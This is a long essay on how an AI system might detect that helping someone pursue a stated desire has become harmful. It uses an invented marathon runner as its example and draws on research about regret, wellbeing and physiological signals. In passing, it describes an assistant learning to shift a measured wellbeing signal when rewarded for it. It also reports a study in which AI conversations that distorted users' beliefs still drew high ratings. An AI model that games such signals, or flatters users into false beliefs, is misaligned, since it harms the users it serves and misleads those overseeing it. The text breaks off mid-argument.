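# How an AI system could detect that pursuing a stated desire has become harmful

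## When pursuing a stated desire turns harmful

People rely on AI systems to help them get what they want, such as a training plan, a way out of debt or company in the evenings. The system keeps the request, tracks progress and adjusts its advice. This usually serves the person well, but a pursuit can become harmful while the person keeps asking for it in the same words. A system that looks only at the request and progress cannot detect this change. Five kinds of evidence might reveal it: the regret people report, their answers to short questions during the day, how their lives go over months and years, measurements of their bodies, and records of what they do.

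A person can describe a desire badly from the start, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Van Roy (2025) begins with this example in *Reward Learning*, lecture notes that also cite Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. A desire can also be sound at first and become harmful later, and current training methods are poorly suited to detecting that change. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers rely heavily on short-term signals, such as conversation ratings and choices between pairs of answers, and so risk favouring immediate satisfaction over long-term welfare. A person may well keep giving the assistant high ratings after pursuing the desire has become harmful.

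### A definition

A stated desire is what a person has told the system they want, in the words and at the time they said it. Let x be the extent to which the person has pursued it, in hours, money or kilometres. Let P(x) be the measure of progress that the system tracks. Let V(x) be the value to the person of pursuing the desire to that extent, counting everything that follows from it in their life. Desire reversal begins at the point where

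V′(x) < 0 while P′(x) > 0,

provided that no later rise in V repays the fall. From there on, each further step brings the person closer to what they asked for and leaves them worse off, although they have not withdrawn the request.

The definition concerns the effect of further pursuit, so someone past the turn may still be better off than if they had never begun. V(x) can exceed V(0) while V′(x) is negative, and easing off would still help them. Nobody can measure V directly, because "worse off" means worse off than the same person would have been without the further pursuit, and nobody observes that counterfactual. The condition on P matters in practice because any competent assistant would review the plan if progress stalled when harm began.

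In an invented example, a 36-year-old woman who has run a marathon in 3 hours 12 minutes tells an AI assistant in January that she wants to finish one in under three hours. The assistant writes her weekly plan, reads the data from her watch and predicts her finishing time. Here x is her training, P is the number of minutes by which her predicted time has fallen, and V is the effect of the whole effort on her life. Her target is demanding. According to *Quantitative Analysis of 92 12-Week Sub-elite Marathon Training Plans*, recreational runners who finish in two and a half to three hours average 91.7 km a week, against 56.2 km for those who take four to four and a half hours. Training at that level normally hurts, so her discomfort alone doesn't show that pursuing the goal has become harmful.

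### Five ways it happens

The simplest is overshoot, where a good desire is pursued too far. Grant and Schwartz's *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2011) reviews evidence from across psychology for inverted-U effects, in which something beneficial becomes harmful beyond a certain level. V follows the same curve here, rising, flattening and then falling. Suppose the runner gains health and speed up to 90 km a week. At 115 km, her predicted time still improves slightly, but she is ill every month.

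*Molecular Biomarkers of Training Responses* (Mănescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms sports medicine uses for three kinds of performance loss in training. Functional overreaching is a short, deliberate drop in performance that rest reverses, often followed by a gain. In non-functional overreaching, recovery takes longer than planned. Overtraining syndrome is a lasting loss of performance, with fatigue and disturbances across several bodily systems. The most practical way to tell these states apart is by how long the athlete takes to recover, which an assistant cannot know on the day of a bad performance.

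A reversal can also happen because wanting outlasts liking. Wanting is the drive to seek or continue something, and liking is the pleasure taken in it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the two depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions stopped pursuing food, yet they still licked their lips normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system increased pursuit without increasing the facial signs of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives wanting and that liking does not depend on it. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-responsive, sometimes for years, and drug-related cues then trigger bursts of desire out of proportion to any pleasure.

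Wanting can grow even when liking does not fall. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported that their wanting grew while their liking stayed high and stable. An assistant that looks only for a loss of enjoyment may therefore miss such cases. The theory was first developed to explain drug addiction, and its extension to gambling, eating or shopping is newer. The most striking support for that extension comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45 percent of those who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling or buying. In a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found signs that wanting grew as liking declined (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts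 of human-AI relationships*).

The evidence for running is thinner and comes largely from what athletes say about themselves. Some of those interviewed for *A new temporal framework for the passionate engagement journey of ultra-endurance athletes* described moods that depended on training and an inner pressure to keep going. One thought that running more than 100 km was unhealthy but would "go crazy" doing nothing. It is unknown whether their brains resemble those of people with addictions. The runner in the example might feel an urgent need to run every morning and enjoy almost none of it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this kind of "wanting" from the ordinary, reasoned kind, which has a goal that a person can declare, whereas the urge responds mainly to cues. Her request to the assistant expresses a declared goal, but her behaviour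 six months later may express the urge.

Pursuing a stated desire can also become harmful when the person changes their mind. Suppose a runner has asked an assistant to help her improve her race time. By June she cares more about a new choir, but she has not told the assistant, perhaps out of habit or because she has told everyone at work about the race. The running now matters less to her, although nothing about it has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to judge a whole course of action by whether the person would endorse it given their preferences at some end date T. This accounts for changes in preferences, but the verdict depends on T. The runner might reject the project in June, endorse it on the evening of the race and be indifferent to it five years later.

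A desire based on a false belief is different because pursuing it may never have been worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* retells a stock philosophical example about an orphan raised in a monastery. He is offered a life as a monk, a cook or a gardener, and chooses to stay a monk because he has no conception of the other two, though one of them might have suited him better. Suppose the runner wants the time because she believes it will earn her a place in her club's team, but the club has dropped the event. V then falls from the first week, or from the week of the club's decision, while P rises as before.

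Much of what people ask for is a means that they believe will lead to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an optimiser can do when it confuses the two. Its example has three states. A common state gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. An intermediate goal gives a reward of −1 for every step spent there. A final goal gives a large reward, M, and can only be reached through the intermediate goal. Suppose the reward that the system learns credits the intermediate goal with just one twentieth of M. If M is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay at the intermediate goal forever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst result attainable. The example proves that a small confusion can have this effect, but not how often real systems make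 this mistake. An assistant that treated weekly mileage as valuable in itself would be making the same mistake on a small scale.

A pursuit that is harmless in itself can still do harm by displacing other things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a randomised trial with 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4 percent of whom used it most often for productivity. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and its members met more people in person. Some described asking friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The effect is small and rests on self-report, but it is causal evidence that using AI for ordinary tasks can reduce people's contact with others, even though nobody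 asked for that. In the runner's case, the long run might have replaced Sunday breakfast with her sister. Psychologists describe a stronger version of this displacement, which they call obsessive passion. *How physical activity and passion color the passage of time* describes the activity taking up more and more of a person's life and identity, conflicting with the rest of their life and becoming hard to give up.

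These forms overlap. An urge to run can cause overshoot, and overshoot displaces other things. The distinctions still matter because the forms call for different responses. A lighter plan helps with overshoot but doesn't correct a false belief.

### Costs worth bearing, and plain failure

Pain alone is not a sign of reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a visit to the dentist, where one weighs present pain against future pain, and an achievement that takes years of considerable discomfort but may still be good for the person who chooses it. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve people's wellbeing, also accepts that intense pain can contribute to a good life in the long run. The proviso in the definition is there for such cases. In Van Roy's three-state example, the costly state is worth passing through to reach M but not worth settling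 in.

Injury is not a much better sign of harm than pain. *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics* followed 7,391 runners with Garmin watches, and 57.8 percent had a running injury within 1,000 km. At 91.7 km a week, the invented runner covers that distance in eleven weeks, so an injury would be unremarkable even if the project were good for her. Her mileage is also a poor guide, because the evidence on it conflicts. In the Garmin study, runners who reported weeks of more than 105 km were among those with the fewest new injuries, whereas the studies reviewed in *The New York City Marathon* consistently associate higher training volume with more injuries. Part of the conflict may come from counting injuries per kilometre, since a runner at 100 km a week reaches 1,000 km in ten weeks and one at 25 km a week takes forty. It may also arise because people whose bodies tolerate high mileage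 are the ones who keep it up.

Failing to achieve a desire is also different from being harmed by pursuing it. If she trains well, enjoys it and finishes in 3 hours 4 minutes, she has missed her goal, but pursuing it has not become harmful. If she finishes in 2 hours 58 minutes with a damaged hip and a sister who has stopped calling, she has achieved her goal, but pursuing it may have been harmful since May.

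The opposite error is to assume that long-term goals should always be protected. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a test of AI advice in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as when a user wants to avoid injury but likes extreme workouts. The scenarios stipulate that the long-term goal is the genuine one. That is reasonable for a test, but here the long-term goal has become harmful. An assistant that had learned only to defend goals against passing preferences would respond to the runner's wish for a rest day by reminding her of the three hours.

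### What the five signals might show

Regret is the judgement that a different choice would have been better, and the feeling that comes with it. In August the runner might tell the assistant that she wishes she had never started. Experience sampling, which involves asking people short questions at many moments of ordinary life, might show that she dreads most runs, feels flat during them and cannot stop thinking about the next. Longitudinal outcomes, which are repeated measures of how a life is going over weeks, months or years, might show that she has more sick days, worse reviews at work and fewer evenings with friends than the year before.

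The likely physiological marker for her is heart rate variability, the fluctuation in the time between heartbeats, which a watch can estimate. It tends to fall under strain, but Esco, Fields and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Training Adaptation and Recovery Status in Athletes Using Heart Rate Variability* that it rises in some overreached athletes. They advise comparing a person with their own baseline over weeks. *Morning versus Nocturnal Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Responses* reports that a rise went with good adaptation in recreational runners during a period of overload. A rise could therefore mean that her plan is working or that it is wearing her down.

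Behavioural traces are records of what someone did, gathered without asking them. The assistant might see a runner train on rest days, log sessions on a foot she has reported as injured, or pause her training plan three times and resume it within a day each time. Failed attempts to stop are stronger evidence of harm than heavy involvement, which is also common among contented enthusiasts.

Some signals reveal certain forms of reversal better than others. Overshoot should show in her body sooner than displacement does, and displacement should show in her friendships while her heart and mood still look fine. A false belief may not show in any of the five signals until she learns the truth. In that case, an assistant would do better to ask what the time is for.

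### Signals and theories of wellbeing

Judging that V has started to fall requires a view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort such views into three families. Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. The better versions count only desires about one's life as a whole, or desires one would still have if fully informed. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

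Most of these signals fit one theory of wellbeing better than the others. Experience sampling records momentary feeling, which is what hedonists care about. Regret fits theories of considered preference, since it is a person's own judgment of a choice, made knowing more than they did at the time. Records of health, work and friendships suit objective list theories. Bodily markers match no theory directly, and their usefulness depends on how well they track health or feeling.

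Behaviour is difficult evidence to interpret. On the simplest desire theory, people's choices reveal what is good for them, so a runner who keeps running shows that running benefits her, and her behaviour could never show that it had become harmful. The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows the problem with this theory. The drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and it is free and never runs out. An addict fulfils a great many desires by taking it, but hardly anyone thinks the addiction makes the addict's life better.

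Two sound signals can therefore conflict. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs hedonism with measures of momentary feeling, and the desire theory about whole lives with life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The two measures tend to agree, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises momentary happiness. Similarly, in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on emotional state. Someone who counts friendship as good in itself will see an improvement in that result that a strict hedonist may not. Likewise, the runner might feel wretched on most days of the summer and be glad in October that she did it. More data will not settle which of those facts should count for more. A theory of wellbeing also does not determine how far anyone may interfere.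 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism.

### How to score a signal

Arithmetic from medical testing can be used to compare signals as different as a questionnaire and a pulse. In a hypothetical group of 100 runners, running has become harmful for 20. The signal, a report of dreading most of the week's runs, appears in 14 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80.

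Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the signal appears, here 14 out of 20, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of other cases in which it is absent, here 64 out of 80, or 0.80. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears when a reversal has occurred than when it has not, here 0.70 divided by 0.20, or 3.5. A signal with a ratio of 1 would provide no information. Even with a ratio of 3.5, only 14 of the 30 runners who report dread have had a reversal, because runners who have not had one outnumber those who have by four to one in the whole group. Bayesian updating combines the likelihood ratio with these starting odds.

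AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random false one, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 20 runners with each of the 80 gives 1,600 pairs. In 896 of them, only the runner past the turn reports dread, and another 608 are ties because both runners give the same answer, so the AUC is (896 + 304) / 1,600, or 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which runners have passed the turn, and for desire reversal that is the hardest thing to find out.

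A signal needs more than accuracy in a study to be usable, so each of the five is also assessed for noise, manipulation and privacy. Noise is movement in the reading that has nothing to do with a reversal, such as a change caused by a bad night's sleep before the questionnaire. Manipulation is shifting the reading without any change in the person's life. The runner may do this to look fine, and the company may do it to keep her subscription. The assistant may also learn to do it if the reading is a training target, meaning that the assistant is rewarded when the reading improves. Privacy concerns what someone must record to obtain the signal and what else the record reveals. For example, the watch that measures the runner's pulse also stores the street where every run begins.

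## Self-reported regret

Someone who feels regret has tried to imagine what would have happened if they had chosen differently, which nobody can observe. When the runner says in August that she should have eased off in May, she is comparing the summer she had with one she imagines. None of the other four signals includes such an estimate. Hers may be wrong, and she cannot make one at all if she doesn't know what she has lost by running.

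### What counts as regret

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters, who define regret as an emotion of self-blame that rests on a comparison. People can be disappointed without blaming themselves, simply because an outcome is worse than they had hoped. If a heatwave ruins a race, a runner may be bitterly disappointed and still think she was right to train for it.

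Guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, usually to someone else. A runner can feel guilty about missing her sister's birthday for a training camp and still believe the camp was the better choice for her. A change of taste involves no fault, since someone who now prefers singing can look back on her running years with pleasure. So "I don't enjoy this any more" is not a report of regret, but it is a good reason to ask whether she still wants to run the race she is training for.

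Most surveys leave respondents to make these distinctions. Guo and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with "I feel regret about this phone use session" and deliberately did not define "regret", so the ratings probably include some guilt and disappointment. Zeelenberg and Pieters also separate regret about how a person decided from regret about the outcome. A runner who entered a marathon on a whim might regret deciding that way even though the year went well. Only regret about the outcome bears directly on V, the value of the pursuit to her.

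The wording of the question also affects how well her answer indicates a reversal. To answer "Do you regret taking up the marathon?", she has to compare V(x) with V(0), and she may truthfully say no long after the turn. "Do you regret the training you did this month?" is closer to a question about V′(x), the effect of going further, which defines a reversal.

### When to ask

Researchers have asked people about regret at times ranging from moments to years after the event. In 2021, *Reflect, not Regret*, by Cho, Choi and colleagues, studied 29 young Android users in Korea, whose phones showed a question as soon as they left one of four apps. The question disappeared after five minutes so that the study recorded only immediate regret. Guo and colleagues waited until eight in the evening to show people screenshots of their own sessions, both to avoid interrupting them and because they thought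 that weighing a choice against its alternatives takes some reflection. Eoin Whelan, an Irish researcher, asked 389 people aged 20 to 24 what they regretted about their teenage years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?*, which reprints an account by the psychologist Chris Ferguson.

These delays should produce different answers. Guo and colleagues summarise a 1995 proposal by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec that people regret what they did more in the short term and what they failed to do more in the long term. For example, someone may regret a foolish purchase this week but regret never learning a language for decades.

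The runner can regret both running 115 km a week and giving up Sunday breakfasts with her sister that same summer. If her regrets follow the usual time course, she will regret the heavy training in August, and ten years later she will regret missing the breakfasts. An assistant that asks for a rating after each run would therefore record many regrets about sore legs but almost none about her sister.

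Asking people about regret can also change how much they report. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that showing people a detailed summary of their phone use may itself cause temporary regret, and participants in Guo and colleagues' study looked through their own screenshots every evening before rating them. The level of regret in one study is therefore a poor guide to the level in another that asked a different question and gave people different reminders.

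### Regret and intention

Most recent measurements concern phones, because a phone session has a clear beginning and end and people can rate dozens of sessions in a week. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for seven days. The participants were aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates at one university, and all heavy social media users. Each wore an $80 smartwatch and carried a phone that logged which apps they opened. When they closed a social media or video app, they received a short survey in which they rated from 1 to 7 how much they regretted the session and how meaningful it had been, and reported whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended.

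This produced 1,445 rated sessions, half of them under 90 seconds. Average regret was 3.46, just below the middle of the scale. About a fifth of the variation in regret was between people and the rest was between sessions by the same person, so regret depended much more on the occasion than on the person. Some of the variation between sessions must be noise, however, because a single question can't measure a complicated feeling precisely.

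The gap between intended and actual use predicted regret much better than duration did. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with 0.76 points more regret, compared with 0.36 points for the same increase in duration. When Ahmed and colleagues entered both in one model, the figure for the gap fell only slightly, to 0.72, while the figure for duration halved to 0.18. They conclude that people mind losing control of their time more than the amount of time they spend. The interviews fit this conclusion, with one participant saying of overrunning, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it."

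The comparison is somewhat biased against duration, though. The phone measured duration, while participants reported both the gap and their regret, moments apart, in the same survey. Someone who already regrets a session may well remember having meant to keep it short, so the regret would produce the gap. People who tend to choose high numbers will also give higher answers to both questions. And because the median session lasted 1.4 minutes and the longest 149, a linear model could easily understate how strongly duration is related to regret.

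Guo and colleagues avoided the overlap by asking about intention first. Their 17 participants said why they were opening an app as they opened it, and rated their regret only that evening. People most regretted sessions with no specific goal, followed by sessions meant for browsing social media, and they regretted getting things done the least. Duration was again a significant predictor, even with intention and activity in the same model. So intention matters when people state it in advance, but the later study's survey may partly explain why duration's effect halved there.

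The studies by Guo and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues also examined regret about specific activities within apps. Guo and colleagues had a language model label 34,313 screenshots, and it agreed with human coders on about four in five. People most regretted viewing content recommended by an algorithm and reading comments, and they least regretted messaging and searching. Cho and colleagues had found a similar contrast between passive and active features. Their participants regretted at least part of 26.5 percent of the sessions they were asked about, and in 60 percent of those cases they regretted only part of the session. A single rating for each session would not have shown this. The runner, too, may regret only the second run on Tuesdays, which would be useful for her assistant to know.

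The evidence that people regret drifting from what they set out to do is weaker than it first appears. In interviews, participants in both studies said they regretted opening an app to write to a friend and ending up in a feed. Ahmed and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues as showing that regret is highest when behaviour departs from the original goal, but the measured effect was tiny. Average regret was 2.87 when people meant to communicate and did only that, and 3.02 when they also did something else. It was 3.95 when they had set out to browse social media. Guo and colleagues tested only drift from communication to other activities, and other kinds may matter more.

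That last figure is the most relevant one for desire reversal. People who intended to browse and then did so regretted it more than people who had been sidetracked. In a reversal, the stated desire stays in place and the person's behaviour may match it. Looking for a gap between plans and behaviour is a sensible way to catch compulsive scrolling, but a system that did this would not flag a runner who plans to run 115 km and does so, even if the running has become harmful.

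### The value of what was given up

Regret theory, which Cho and colleagues borrow from economics, helps explain why people regret one session and not another. People are liable to regret a choice when the best reward they think they could have had instead exceeds the reward they got. Regret can therefore rise even if the activity stays just as pleasant, because the alternative has become more valuable.

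Participants in Cho and colleagues' study regretted using their phones when they should have been studying or asleep, or when they were eating with friends. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was 0.30 points higher for sessions between midnight and ten in the morning than for sessions at other times, after allowing for duration. They also estimated that regret was 0.18 points higher after people had switched from a work app, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.42, so the true effect could be zero.

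This makes regret a promising signal of displacement, the form of reversal in which a harmless pursuit crowds out something better. The runner can report missing breakfast with her sister, which her pulse would not show. But she has to think of the breakfast first, because B is the best alternative that occurs to her. People who have given something up for long enough may stop seeing it as an alternative.

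Regret does not reliably make people stop. Participants in Cho and colleagues' study kept returning to features they had already marked as regrettable, which the researchers attribute to a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. An assistant therefore cannot infer from continued use that a person has no regrets, or assume that a person with regrets will soon correct the problem alone.

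### Predicting regret in advance

Regret comes after the fact, so a system that could predict it would be useful. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict it using only information available before a session began. They counted a session as regretful if its regret rating was above that person's median, which gave 495 regretful sessions and 950 others. They used phone data such as the hour, the day of the week, recent screen time and how often the person had been switching between apps. They also used heart rate, skin temperature, movement and steps from the watch.

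They tested the models on people whose other sessions were in the training data and on people with no sessions in it. The table gives the average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a regretful session above a non-regretful one.

| Information used | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Smartwatch | 0.701 | 0.565 |
| Phone and smartwatch | 0.740 | 0.555 |

For new users, the models did little better than guessing. The estimates here assume that the scores of regretted and other sessions follow bell curves of equal width, and that a designer sets an alarm to go off before one in five of the sessions people would not regret. With an AUC of 0.740, people would regret about 58 percent of the sessions that set off the alarm. With the new users' AUC of 0.536, they would regret about 38 percent, compared with 34 percent of all sessions.

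On average, the watch improved predictions very little. It raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.791 for one person but made predictions worse for another. It also contributed little physiological information. When Ahmed and colleagues used an algorithm to discard uninformative measurements, it dropped both heart rate and skin temperature. The combined model kept the previous day's step count and screen time, the current day's screen time, and the day of the week.

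Those four measurements may have inflated the better results. All of them describe a day more than a moment, and the researchers split each known user's sessions at random, using 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Sessions from the same day would usually have landed in both sets. Yesterday's step count, for example, is the same for every session on a given Tuesday and almost uniquely identifies that day. If a participant regretted most of that Tuesday's sessions, a model could learn to associate the step count with regret and score well on the Tuesday sessions in the test set without learning to predict regret on new days. Training on the first five days and testing on the last two would be fairer. Ahmed and colleagues mention splits by time when they introduce their evaluation, but their methods describe random ones.

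The 0.740 figure is therefore probably higher than a real assistant would achieve, because it must always make predictions for days it hasn't seen. Scores also varied widely between people. Only five of the 19 people with usable watch data averaged at least 0.70, the usual threshold for acceptable discrimination, and one of those five scored 0.96. One person also supplied about 17 percent of all the sessions. A week of data from 21 people gives little basis for predicting who would reach the threshold in a larger group.

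### Harms that people do not regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much harm may produce no regret. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using a tool so that researchers did not have to read them. A language model graded each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations.

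Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, received a thumbs up more often than average. An assistant that relied on ratings given at the time would have concluded that it was doing especially well.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They fell well below average where people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. They also fell well below average where people had taken on value judgements that were not theirs. But ratings stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies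 against them. They ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most of them said they still believed and expressed no regret.

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's statement of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. They identified adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates the whole conversation and doesn't measure regret. In its summary of the research, Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical and tend to rate conversations that stand out.

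The ratings therefore cannot show how much regret follows each kind of harm. The cases are still informative because they include people who suffered serious losses and were grateful for the advice that led to them. To regret a choice, a person must see that things have gone badly and that their choice was a cause. A false belief can keep them from seeing either. For example, if the runner thinks her exhaustion proves that the training is working, every bad week will make her more confident in it.

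The study must also have missed a good deal of ordinary regret, because Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. Someone who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Thursday has no particular reason to reopen the chat and say so. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could ask how things turned out, though it could still miss harm that the person hasn't recognized.

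These losses compound quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60 percent of runners past the turn notice that something is wrong, 70 percent of those blame the running, and 80 percent of those tell the assistant. Multiplying the three gives a sensitivity of 0.34. If 10 percent of runners who are not past the turn also say they regret their training, perhaps after a bad week, the likelihood ratio of a stated regret is 3.4.

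If running has become harmful for 20 percent of the whole group, the probability that it has become harmful for a particular runner rises to 46 percent if that runner expresses regret and falls only to 16 percent if they don't. With numbers like these, an assistant should take expressed regret seriously but treat its absence as very weak evidence that running is harmless. Even sincere regret may not settle the question, since people can misjudge their past as well as their present.

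### Regret compared with what?

If the runner does answer and rates her regret about training 5 out of 7, that number is hard to interpret alone, because people regret many things. Whelan's study responded to claims by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that young people widely regret their social media use, and added the comparison with other regrets that such claims lack. Whelan asked participants to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years from 1 to 7. As Marginal Revolution reports, spending too much time on social media came 13th. Not sticking up for oneself came first, followed by being too self-conscious, not documenting memories, not learning practical skills and not getting help with mental health.

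Four of those five are things people failed to do, as Gilovich and Medvec's time course would predict after several years. Time on social media may have ranked low because it did little harm, or because it is something people did, and regret about actions fades. People may also have reported its harm as a different regret. Someone who spent every evening on a phone at 15 could say at 22 that they regret never having learned to cook.

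Regret about social media did not predict participants' life satisfaction. Only regrets about not working harder at school and not exercising were associated with lower satisfaction. Ferguson suggests that regret about social media may reflect public alarm about the technology more than anything important in people's lives. That is possible, and it would mean that news coverage can lead people to regret something. However, all the participants had used social media as teenagers, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without it.

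An assistant should ask about regret over several things at once. If the runner rates her regret at 5 for her marathon, her job and her evening class, she may be having a bad month or may be hard on herself. A 5 for the marathon and a 2 for everything else would suggest much more strongly that the marathon is the problem. It would also help to know how much regret other runners report ten weeks before a race, when training is hardest and many might wish they had never entered.

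The assistant could also compare her regret with her own past reports. Ahmed and colleagues measured each session against the person's median for the week, which works for finding the worse moments in an ordinary week but could hide a reversal over a year. If her regret rose from 2 in the spring to 5 in the autumn and stayed there, a median that moved with it would soon make 5 look normal. The assistant would have to keep a baseline from the early months, when the training was still doing her good, and continue comparing her answers with that.

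## Does later regret show that the pursuit was bad?

Anyone who treats later regret as a sign of harm relies on an argument with three steps:

1. The later self knows more about how the pursuit turned out.
2. The later self judges it by the values that matter.
3. So if the later self regrets the pursuit, it was harmful, and if she does not, it was not.

People often fail to notice or report regret, but the argument has problems even when they know how they feel and say so honestly. Two invented endings to the runner's year help show why. In one, she misses her target time and permanently damages her hip, yet in October she is glad she trained as she did. In the other, she finishes in 2 hours 58 minutes, in good health, and wishes she had never tried. By this argument, the training harmed her only in the second case.

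### What the later self knows

The later self does have an advantage, because someone who has been through an experience usually knows more about it. The philosopher L. A. Paul goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, and argues that people cannot know what some experiences are like until they have had them. Her main example is becoming a parent. She argues that people cannot tell beforehand how much parenthood would be worth to them, because much of its value lies in what it is like. Critics reply that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about parenthood. The runner had run marathons before, but she did not know what a summer of 115 km weeks was like until October.

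Hindsight bias can also mislead her. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. If she slips on a wet kerb in July and tears a tendon, she may decide by October that anyone could have seen an injury coming. She may then blame herself for a sensible plan, when she has reason to regret only the injury.

Luck can distort gladness in the same way. In an example from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, you miss your flight, and the plane crashes with no survivors. You cannot regret the broken promise, but your friend should still have kept it. Thomas Nagel retells the case in his review of Wallace's book *The View from Here* in the *London Review of Books*.

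A more serious difficulty is that even in October she knows little about how the summer would have gone if she had eased off in May. If she imagines the breakfasts with her sister but not the restlessness she might have felt, she will judge the running unfairly.

She may not even remember the actual summer well. In *What must be lost*, Bailey (2023) argues that people whose emotional outlook changes risk losing their knowledge of what earlier experiences were like, and can no longer make sense of why they felt as they did. A runner who has lost interest in competing might remember her long runs as drudgery, even though she loved them at the time.

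### Which values count

Paul's account supports the claim that the later self knows more, but it undermines the claim that she judges by the right values, because the experiences Paul describes also change what people care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will cost him his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he inherits, gives money away while young, and regrets it at fifty. He may have every fact right, but it isn't obvious why his values at fifty should determine whether he acted well in his youth.

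Sometimes the pursuit changes a person's values. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines someone wondering whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. This person now doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. Service would make them tough and respectful and lead them to value those traits, so they can predict that they would be glad to have joined. Harman argues that this is not a good reason to join. Months of hard training could have a similar effect on the runner, who might come to value endurance so highly that a damaged hip seems acceptable.

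People's preferences can also adjust to what they have lost. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive and illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox would have done better with the grapes, as the preface to the 2016 edition points out, but a measure that counts only satisfied wants would not register this loss, since he no longer wants them. Similarly, a runner who can no longer race because of an injury may decide that she never much liked racing. She would then report no regret, and the injury would be the cause of her contentment.

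Not every such adjustment is suspect. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their possibilities. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but thinks Elster fails to say how. Colburn argues that an adaptive preference has an explanation the person can't be aware of while holding it. It isn't enough that the preference formed unconsciously, because people don't consciously form their desires for food and sleep either. An injured runner who says she is learning to love swimming because she can't race knows why her preferences have changed. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Someone in the fox's position will sincerely give a different reason, so asking them will not always expose the adaptation.

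### Being glad of a bad choice

Some people who know the facts and are thinking clearly are still glad they made a choice that was bad for them. Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering whether to conceive a child. Having a child now would make it much harder for her to get a good education, and she would be a better mother if she waited. But she can predict that she will love the child and be glad that he exists. She might conclude that she should conceive because she will be glad she did.

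Harman assumes that she should wait, and looks for the flaw in the reasoning, which seems to rest on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. The principle is that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge their value.

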